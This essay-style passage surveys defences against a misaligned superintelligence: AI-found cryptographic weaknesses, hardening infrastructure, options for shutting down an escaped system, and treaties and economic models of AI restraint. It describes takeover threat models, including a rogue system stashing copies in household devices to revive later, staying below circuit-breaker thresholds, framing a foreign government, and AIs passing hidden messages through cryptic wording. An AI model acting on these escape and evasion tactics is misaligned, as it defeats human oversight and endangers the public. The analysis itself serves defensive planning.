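Progress in computing changes this very little. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could make computing power about 10¹² times as effective for AI, and that chips approaching Landauer's limit could multiply that gain by about 10⁶. Most of the software gain would probably not speed up a search through keys. Even if all of it did, defenders could cancel both gains by making the key 60 bits longer, with almost no extra computation.

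The energy limit protects shorter keys much less. Trying every 128-bit key at the same minimum energy per key would take about as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in 100 days. No current computer is anywhere near that efficient, but a defence against a superintelligence should not depend on its computers being inefficient.

Quantum search can find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, and since those steps can be reversible, Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for them. But the steps have to run one after another, and a hundred machines finish only ten times as fast as one. At a trillion steps a second, a billion billion machines would still need about eight billion years. Quantum search on its own therefore doesn't seem to threaten a 256-bit key.

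A mathematical shortcut is more dangerous, because it avoids most of the search. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and trying a billion a second would take roughly 13 billion years. But a person can solve a long message by hand in an afternoon by counting how often each letter appears. The number of keys only determines how long it would take to try them all. People trust practical ciphers largely because experts have looked for faster attacks and failed to find any.

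### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to find attacks that those experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results from July. One was an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a version of AES that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. AES is the most widely used cipher for people who already share a key. Neither result affected any system in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone could confirm that it worked. Confirming a small speed-up against AES takes far more expert attention.

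On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found an attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of these standards. The attack would need a quantum computer. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits explains that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

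A separate discovery caused more alarm. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards set by the US standards agency, NIST. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

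Nobody has said publicly which standards are affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that it is unclear whether the findings weaken those standards or break them completely. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Prince's advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

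Both are forms of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can listen to. The official remedy also suggests that the flaws are there, since post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods. If so, the discoveries affect some kinds of secrecy much more than others:

| Kind of secrecy | What protects it | What AI systems found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
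| One-time pad | The intercepted text carries no information about the message | Nothing that could affect the proof |
| Shared-key cipher, such as AES | Long keys, and no known shortcut that is fast enough | A better attack on a version with fewer rounds |
| Public-key methods now in wide use, such as RSA | Mathematical problems that seem hard for ordinary computers | Probably the undisclosed weaknesses |
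| Post-quantum public-key methods based on lattices | Problems that seem hard even for quantum computers | A slight theoretical weakening |

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* suggests that public-key cryptography may be fundamentally breakable, because any mathematical structure neat enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be neat enough for an eavesdropper to work it out. As further evidence, it cites an attack from August 2026, which researchers proved with help from AI. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security threshold. A handful of attacks can't establish that all public-key cryptography will fail, but if it does, people will need to share keys in advance, as Alice and Bob do with their pad.

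The joint statement says that the flaws "have always existed". A failed wall exposes what is behind it only from then on, but a mathematical flaw in encryption also exposes old messages that an attacker has kept. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. New algorithms protect only what people send after adopting them. A one-time pad also protects old messages, provided both copies of the key have been destroyed.

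Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the episode has made agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly, the real measure of readiness. Agility works if defenders learn of a flaw before attackers use it, as they did here because two companies reported what their models had found. A misaligned superintelligence would have strong reason to keep such a discovery secret. To protect secrets from such a system, defenders should prefer one-time pads where they can deliver them, and long shared keys elsewhere.

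### Whether people could harden the world in time

*Hardening against AI takeover* objects that many of the RAND paper's safeguards have already failed against human attackers. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap and sabotaged machinery at an Iranian nuclear site. Attackers can trick people into opening a Faraday cage or handing over a key, and even a slow link can carry a short message. The commentary concludes that nobody should expect such measures to hold against a superintelligence by default.

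This is a strong objection to relying on existing installations, but a weaker one to the RAND method. An air gap fails when people carry infected equipment across it, and better practices can make that rarer. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also rely on several layers, so one failure need not be fatal. Still, the layers often depend on the same few people following the rules, and a proof about one-time pads doesn't make them more likely to do so.

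Having enough time is a harder problem, because the RAND paper calls for defenders to re-examine their security repeatedly and thoroughly. According to the commentary, this may take years, which is too long if AI systems quickly go from roughly human ability to superintelligence.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. After the December findings, they brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. An urgent warning can therefore speed up the work by years. But even these two companies, which are rich, unusually skilled and learned of the flaw early, need months to replace one layer of their defences, and a water company with thirty-year-old pumps will probably take much longer.

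Hardening also needs political support, and according to the commentary, probably too few decision-makers take the danger seriously. It recommends that governments give fewer people access to weapons of mass destruction and critical infrastructure, and require more people to agree before anyone can use them. These steps would also make ordinary sabotage harder, so they are worth taking even if they wouldn't stop a superintelligence. The commentary acknowledges that nobody can yet rule out the RAND approach against every kind of attack.

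### Keeping a secret and staying alive

Even perfect secrecy protects only what depends on a secret. It can help keep people alive if a dangerous machine obeys only orders that carry a valid code, because an attacker that can't forge the code can't use the machine without bypassing the check. The attacker might still be able to build a machine of its own.

The commentary describes an AI system that kills 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, to frighten the rest into submission. To prevent this, defenders would have to protect food, water, nuclear power plants, self-driving cars and many kinds of weapon, and guard against biological weapons that the system might invent. Perfect secrecy would not protect Alice and Bob, because AIvan could cause a famine without reading their messages. An expanding optimiser might also harm them without intending to, by taking the land and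 energy they live on.

Physical barriers also lack the huge advantage that cryptography gives defenders. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost nothing to the defender's work, whereas doubling the thickness of a wall roughly doubles its cost and may only double the work of breaking through it. Trying every 256-bit key would take more energy than the Sun will emit in the rest of its life, but a few kilograms of explosive could open the room where Bob keeps his copy of the key.

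An attacker whose resources keep growing will eventually have enough for almost any physical attack. If AIvan's resources double every year, a barrier that takes a thousand times as many resources to break delays it by only about ten more years. If they double every month, the extra delay is about ten months.

Delay is a large part of what Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope to gain, because it gives people "breathing room to observe, respond, and adapt". An AI system attacking a dam would have to get machines or human helpers to it, and people may notice them on the way. But to end the attack, people would also have to stop the system itself, which by then may be running on thousands of computers in many countries.

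## Cutting off a system that has already spread

If a misbehaving AI system runs on one known set of computers, people can try to stop it by switching those computers off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this assumes people find the danger in time, can reach the machines, and do not create an even greater hazard by shutting them down.

Scribner (2026) reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that President Trump has hinted at technology for stopping AI systems, saying that we "always have something to stop them". But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that no US official, federal or state, could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system. Officials would have to find its computers and, if the companies involved refused to act, would probably have to go to court. Even if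 they cut the power, backup generators might keep the data centre running, as on-site power did in two recent cases when data centres lost grid power.

That is the outlook for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers a worse case, in which a system is spreading across the globe and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three options that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs that attack the system.

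### A pulse from nuclear explosions

A nuclear weapon could be exploded high above the Earth to try to wreck the computers that the system runs on. The explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which causes voltage surges in wires and circuits below. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it.

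Buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would reduce those 500 volts to about 50. Large data centres may be shielded in a similar way. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

The strongest part of the pulse would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A system that detected the first explosions could copy itself elsewhere during the pauses.

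Even if the United States had enough suitable weapons, the pulse would have to damage the system more than it damaged people's ability to fight back. It could ruin power grids and telephone networks, while a system with shielded robots or stored backups might recover. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from retaliating against what would look to them like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold.

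If the government knows which data centres the system is using, it can cut their power with far less damage. Otherwise, it has to cripple much of the world and hope that no copy survives.

### Why the internet has no off switch

Shutting down the internet could stop the system from copying itself to new computers and keep existing copies from working together. But the internet has no central off switch. Vermeer counts about 200,000 separately run networks. Each network sends its neighbours the addresses it can reach, using a shared set of rules called the border gateway protocol, and the neighbours pass this information on. If one route fails, traffic can take another.

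A few very large networks, known as Tier 1 providers, form the backbone of the internet. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly all of it would become unreachable. The US government would need control of almost all of these networks at the same moment to make this happen. There is no published list of these companies, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring software might also reverse the change automatically, and a capable AI system might find its own routes through smaller networks.

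Vermeer considers the domain name system an easier target. The system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, stored copies of their records would keep the system working for a while, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. However, names exist mainly for people's convenience, so an AI system could keep using the internet with a list of numerical addresses, while the people trying to stop it could no longer find one another's websites.

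Governments could also disconnect the equipment itself. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. A few exchanges carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so disabling the largest 10 to 20 and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain. Vermeer believes nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in time.

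When many links connect two regions, separating them completely is much harder than severely disrupting the connection. Suppose people have a 95% chance of cutting any given link, independently of the others. Their chance of cutting every link is 36% if there are 20 links and 0.6% if there are 100, even though on average they would cut 95 of the 100.

The links that survive may be enough for the system's existing copies to keep working together. Like a slow link out of a data centre, they would delay the system's copying of itself much more than its messages. Copies with the same goal might also need few instructions, because each could predict what the others would do.

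Shutting down the internet to delay the system would do serious harm. Banks, traffic systems, emergency services and the controls of power and water plants depend on the internet, and people would have to organise the hunt for the system without it. Vermeer thinks attacks on routing or domain names might shut down most of the internet for a time, but doubts they would stop a very capable system from communicating.

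### AI programs that hunt or starve the system

Vermeer also considers two kinds of AI program that could pursue the system onto the computers it had taken over. The first, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the system. The second, a hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the system's copies.

Both would have to break into computers at least as well as the system did. Digital vermin would also have to keep changing to survive the system's counterattacks. Ideally they would contain a switch to turn them off after the crisis, but the system might find the switch and use it first. Until someone turned them off, they would take computing power from any hospital or bank whose machines they had entered.

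A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too. Its clear advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while its opponent would have to steal computing power from many scattered machines. Vermeer considers AI programs more likely to work and less destructive than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but stresses that they are highly speculative, and nobody has built one for this purpose.

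Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the three options, keeping the pulse as a last resort. He concludes that present tools are unlikely to defeat a system that has spread worldwide, so people have to prevent one from spreading that far. But the paper deliberately covers only what one country could do suddenly and with global reach. It leaves out actions that many governments prepare together, which Vermeer expects to matter more.

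### Copies that wait

An internet shutdown would at best contain the system, because every existing copy would still be there. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats containing a system and neutralising it as separate steps. If people lift the restrictions before neutralising the system, they are more or less back where they started.

Gruetzemacher describes how a system could prepare to be cut off by splitting a copy of itself among many household devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments appear to be lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the copy and starts it with a prompt the system wrote in advance. The revived system might run very slowly, but it would have information about how people beat it the first time.

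Destroying most of the copies does not help for long if the rest can multiply. Suppose a response removes 99% of 10,000 copies. If the remaining 100 double every week, there will be 10,000 again in less than seven weeks. The time gained is valuable only if people use it to find the remaining copies or to protect what the system could attack.

Gruetzemacher says that keeping the networks disconnected until people have replaced the computers and network equipment would almost certainly work. But he doubts that governments would choose this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. After months without a sign of the system, the pressure to reconnect would be very strong.

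### A cyberattack with no known attacker

A government may also have to choose its response before it knows that an AI system is responsible. RAND explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, in two-hour sessions. Across the four sessions, 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

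In the first half, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

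In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

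The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. Not knowing whether more attacks would follow also inclined them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions.

In all four runs, players asked whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and which it should turn off first. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, the players realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organise any response.

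Four short games can't show what a real government would do, and the researchers chose a scenario in which control had already been lost. But any president would face the conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it. The game also made the players' task easier by letting them learn the truth after a week. A capable system might plant evidence that incriminated a foreign government, and it could keep spreading while the confusion lasted. If its copies doubled daily, there would be 128 times as many after a week.

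### Acting while a barrier is cheap

Right after an escape there may be a short period when a system depends on a few computers that people can identify, because it has not yet set up copies elsewhere. Gruetzemacher treats this as an especially urgent phase. He sorts responses into three classes according to how much infrastructure people have to shut down:

| What people shut down | Likely damage |
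|---|---|
| At most one data centre | Little disruption to essential services |
| Groups of data centres, parts of the network, or autonomous robots | Economic losses and serious supply shortages |
| Power and production over wide areas | Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water |

Gruetzemacher expects few cases where people need to isolate just two or three data centres. Once a system has left its first data centre, it has probably spread widely, so the cost of stopping it may jump.

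An early response is also easier to justify on weak evidence. Suppose an escaped system would cause $10 trillion of damage. On the first day, isolating one data centre costs $10 million and is sure to stop it. This is worth doing if the chance that the danger is real exceeds one in a million. A month later, people would have to shut down the internet at a cost of $1 trillion, with a 50% chance of success. That is worth doing only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 20%. The evidence needed to justify a response may therefore grow faster than the evidence people gather while they wait.

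People can use the early period well only if they have made most of the decisions beforehand. In September 2026, OpenAI took about two and a half hours after an alert to stop a run on its own computers. Governments are further behind, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). This RAND study found no agreed warning signs for a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

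Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of such an incident and on criteria for detecting one. Governments should track large computing resources, consider requiring developers to report dangerous incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers should decide in advance who needs to be told and when, rehearse this regularly, and prepare containment measures that they can apply quickly. They warn that these measures may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

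For accidents, such as many AI agents driving one another out of control, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices crash. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. He argues that governments could introduce such breakers now without losing much political support. That may be optimistic, since Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

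A system that is resisting control could learn the level that trips a circuit breaker and stay below it. Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise increasingly severe measures against such a system and keep each in force until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. He also suggests requiring robots to obtain regular authorisation from people, with hardware that enforces this, and giving power stations manual shutdown controls that no software can bypass. Governments should prepare food and medical supplies for a long shutdown, because leaders will hesitate to order one that might starve their own citizens.

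Most of these preparations help only in the countries that make them. China issued a guide to security emergencies involving generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But a shutdown in either China or the United States would not reach copies running in the other country. In all four runs of RAND's exercise, the players wanted a private channel for discussing rogue AI with the Chinese government, set up before any crisis began.

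## Borders, treaties and rival AI systems

No single government can shut down a system that has copies in many countries. People might still be safe if the system gained more by leaving them something than by taking everything, or if other powerful systems held it back. A treaty would have to keep anyone from building such a system in the first place.

### A thief that needs what people make

Economists have long studied why powerful rulers do not take everything their subjects own. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies their answers to a misaligned superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. In the model, the system's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper.

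Thompson starts with a legal order strong enough to punish the system, such as by fining it or limiting its electricity. The threat of punishment works only if people would carry it out. Suppose the system could steal some zinc, and the theft would cost people 100. If punishing the system would cost them 30, they will do it, and a system that foresees this will buy the zinc instead. If punishing it means shutting down data centres that run their hospitals and banks, at a cost of 500, they will put up with the theft.

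That burden may well grow. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that companies and armies that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, and that eventually stopping the systems would cut off people's livelihoods. The law could then become ineffective even if no one repealed it.

### When people can leave

Thompson next supposes that the local system is too strong to punish, but that equally strong systems rule elsewhere. If the local system takes everything, people can move to a rival and take much of their ability to produce with them. It can instead skim, taking little enough that they stay.

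An AI system can take less from people when it is easier for them to move to a rival. Suppose people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year. A rival would take 30 tonnes, and they would lose the equivalent of another 10 tonnes a year by moving. They are better off staying as long as the local system takes less than 40 tonnes. If they would lose 50 tonnes a year by moving, the local system could take almost 80.

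The system also has to care enough about the future. Let *δ* be the value today of a tonne it will receive next year. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything once, *s* what it can take each year after people have left, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming. Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Skimming is at least as good if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

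With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, this requires *δ* to be at least two thirds.

| Situation | Value of stealing | Value of skimming | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can leave, *δ* = 0.9 | 190 | 400 | Skim |
| People can't leave and go on mining 100 tonnes, *δ* = 0.9 | 1,000 | 400 | Steal |
| People can leave, *δ* = 0.5 | 110 | 80 | Steal |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But an expanding optimiser can invest the resources it seizes, which gives it a reason to seize them early. If its resources double every year, a tonne next year is worth only half a tonne today, so *δ* is 0.5, which is low enough for it to steal. A system that expects a rival to displace it soon has a similar reason to take everything now.

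### When people cannot leave

For the case where one system rules everywhere, Thompson relies on what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. People who lose everything have little reason, and perhaps no means, to produce much the next year, so the system does better by taxing them than by taking everything. The same inequality applies, but *s* is now low because people produce less rather than because they have left. The system might commit itself to a fixed tax to encourage them to invest.

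Thompson accepts that the AI system might also enslave people, and would then keep them alive but give them food, medical care and education only as far as this raised their output.

In the worst case, the system has a single opportunity to take from people and no stake in their future. It would steal any large surplus, so people defend themselves by producing only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing to steal. To get more, the system has to pay them in advance. Suppose a delivery of zinc is worth 60 to the system on arrival, after what it pays, and it could earn 50 by using its time elsewhere. If it values later delivery at 90% of immediate delivery, the deal is worth 54, which is more than 50, so it pays. At 80%, the deal is worth only 48, so the system ignores people and they live at subsistence level.

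This defence fails if the system can force people to work. Thompson discusses slavery only for a system with a long-term interest in people, but one with a short-term interest could also punish those who refused to produce. Thompson also assumes that a system that ignores people leaves them the resources they need to live.

In this model, even a patient system spares people only if it gains more from their work than from replacing them. Thompson is therefore too optimistic in saying that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient.

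### Whether people would have anything to sell

Thompson argues from comparative advantage. Even if the system mined zinc better than people do, its computing power might be more valuable for designing machines or planning space travel, so it would leave the mining to them.

This accounts for the system's time but not for the land and energy that people use. Suppose the miners hand over 40 tonnes a year, while machines on the same land would produce 1,000 tonnes and use the equivalent of 100 to run. The system then gets 860 tonnes a year less by keeping the miners there. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the stronger side gains more from trade than from taking the other's land.

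In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect human skills to have little or no economic value once AI fully surpasses human ability, so they would give people capital to live on. Under a scheme that the engineer Eric Drexler called Inheritance Day, everyone alive on a chosen date would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, most of it held in trust at first. In an economy growing extraordinarily fast, even a small share could provide a good income.

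The scheme would give people something to trade, but a title to an asteroid is worthless if the AI systems that can reach the asteroid don't honour it. Very fast growth would also make those systems less patient in Thompson's sense, unless what people could offer grew just as fast.

Thompson also considers a system that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the system needs nothing from them. Unless it had some other reason to spare them, economic incentives would give them little protection.

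### Whether rivals would compete

Being able to leave helps only if some rival AI system takes less. Thompson assumes that one does, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Thompson treats colluding rivals as a single monopolist.

Patience, which protects people from a local thief, also makes collusion easier. Suppose two systems each rule a population that mines 100 tonnes a year. Competition would limit each system to 40 tonnes, but they agree to take 60 each and turn away anyone who tries to move. A system that breaks the agreement by taking only 59 tonnes from each population attracts everybody and gets 118 tonnes that year, then 40 a year once competition returns. With a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth 478 tonnes and keeping it is worth 600.

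AI systems may also be better than people at making such agreements. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post, suggests that they might exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words. They might also read one another's code and adopt a shared goal that gives each of them part of what it wants. The post predicts that this will take some time, because systems of roughly human ability will probably be worse than people at modelling other minds.

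People might not notice an agreement between rival AI systems. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI system bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. Human readers found the answer cryptic, but a second AI system worked out the news and changed its investment decision.

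### Many systems with limited powers

Peterson and colleagues nevertheless think a world with many AI systems is safer than a world with one. They regard civilisation as already a superintelligence, since people, companies and states together solve problems that no individual could. It has no single goal, and it serves human interests fairly well because much of it consists of voluntary exchange, which people enter only if they expect to benefit. Peterson and colleagues want AI systems to join civilisation as separate agents that serve different owners, with none strong enough to dominate.

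Their main argument is against trying to make one dominant system safe by giving it the right goal. They argue that anyone with enough control over the first very capable system to choose its goal could use that control to prevent a takeover and spread the technology among many limited systems, so nobody would have to settle what humanity as a whole really wants.

Peterson and colleagues take the United States Constitution as their political model. Its framers tried to prevent tyranny, not to design a perfect government. They set institutions against one another and gave each official only the powers the job required. Limiting powers in this way is known as least authority, and Peterson and colleagues apply it to software. An ordinary program can often use any file that its user can. Under capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, a program can use only what it has been explicitly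 given access to. A spelling checker might be given access to only one document, so an attacker who took control of it could not open other files or connect to the internet.

This kind of security doesn't depend on the attacker being stupid. Peterson and colleagues' best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of security and withstood a test attack that no other software had survived. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as described, so a trap door hidden in a chip could defeat seL4's security.

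People can also build faulty programs on a sound platform. Hackers took $60 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum network, by exploiting a bug in the fund's own program rather than in Ethereum.

The greater obstacle is getting people to use such systems. Peterson and colleagues say most of the industry is unlikely to adopt a secure mechanism that costs even 3% more than an insecure one. They suggest letting secure software grow alongside existing software and gradually replace it, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They consider the American power grid's software the most urgent case.

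Least authority would make critical systems harder for both people and AI systems to attack. It would do much less to limit powers that people grant willingly. An AI system that runs a company needs access to the company's money, staff and machines, and competition will push the owners to grant that access.

### People as casualties of competition

Even a stable balance among AI systems might protect only the AI systems. Bayesian Investor observes that a better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. Cats do better, since people feed them and pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to sterilise cats, which have no say in it. AI systems could likewise keep their promises to one another and still be "an unchecked government" for humans.

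Rival AI systems could do great harm without attacking anyone. Bayesian Investor gives the example of heat from computers. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If AI systems began with as much energy as humanity uses today, after thirteen doublings they would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and the planet would become uninhabitable long before that. A system that stopped growing to protect people would fall behind the others.

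The decentralised approach would forbid such heating as an involuntary harm. But if only AI systems are strong enough to enforce the rule, people again depend on those systems' goodwill. Bayesian Investor concludes that checks and balances between AI systems would at best leave people in a precarious position. That seems right for systems far above human ability. But while people still own and supply much of what AI systems need, a balance among many systems could give people time to prepare a better defence.

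### Why one country's restraint is not enough

A country's border would not protect it from a superintelligence built abroad, even if the country decided not to build one itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a hurried bid for superiority endangers every state. An escaped system could copy itself into foreign data centres or release an engineered disease. If three powers each accept an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one loses control is 27%, and a country that took no part in the race faces the same risk.

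Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose stopping the AI race worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Yudkowsky devised the AI-box game there. They believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but that the political will for it did not yet exist.

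Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers know how to align a superintelligence, which might take decades.

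A treaty against building superintelligence might fail even if nearly every country joined. The longer version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares its draft treaty with the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. That treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has survived those four failures, but if a superintelligence would kill everyone, a treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

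Suppose twenty governments or companies could build a powerful, expanding AI system, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so despite a ban. The chance that none succeeds within ten years is 13%. If enforcement reduces each one's annual chance to 0.1%, the chance that none succeeds rises to 82%.

### Counting chips and watching researchers

The agreement limits the computation that developers may use to train a model. It forbids training with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. By 2025, developers had exceeded the upper limit with many models. People could keep using those models, but further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ operations.

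Inspectors can check compliance with the agreement because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from one Dutch firm, ASML. The agreement would track every new chip and search for existing ones using company records, power consumption data, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored centre. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

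Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored group would need two years at full speed to reach the forbidden level. But Scher and colleagues report that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues think perhaps tens of thousands of people at most have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and intelligence work.

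Restrictions on research are probably the hardest to verify, because developing an idea doesn't require a factory. The agreement could also come too late. Scher and colleagues warn that once existing models can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. Models are much closer to that point in late 2026 than they were when the draft was written.

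### Who enforces the agreement

Countries outside the agreement would get no advanced chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a member suspected of a violation would have five days to answer an inquiry. If evidence showed that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, make narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could make sure that it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence.

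This might work well against a small state, but much less well against the two strongest members, the United States and China. At first they would be the only members of the governing council, which acts by consensus and approves short-notice inspections, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. MIRI's draft partly allows for this by having both countries run independent checks with their own intelligence services. In a serious dispute, each would have to rely on its own intelligence and its own threats.

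Hendrycks and colleagues start from such threats. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or force would be ineffective. The MIRI agreement has both, so their objection applies to it only in part. But they think rival states will restrain one another even without a treaty. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to intervene, whether it expects the rival to lose control or to succeed and dominate everyone else. It can begin by spying and secretly corrupting the training, then attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

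They think the threat is credible because nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground takes three to five times as long. To keep an attack from growing into a war, they recommend placing data centres far from cities, agreeing beforehand on what each kind of sabotage means, and allowing inspections so that rivals don't attack ordinary AI services by mistake. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

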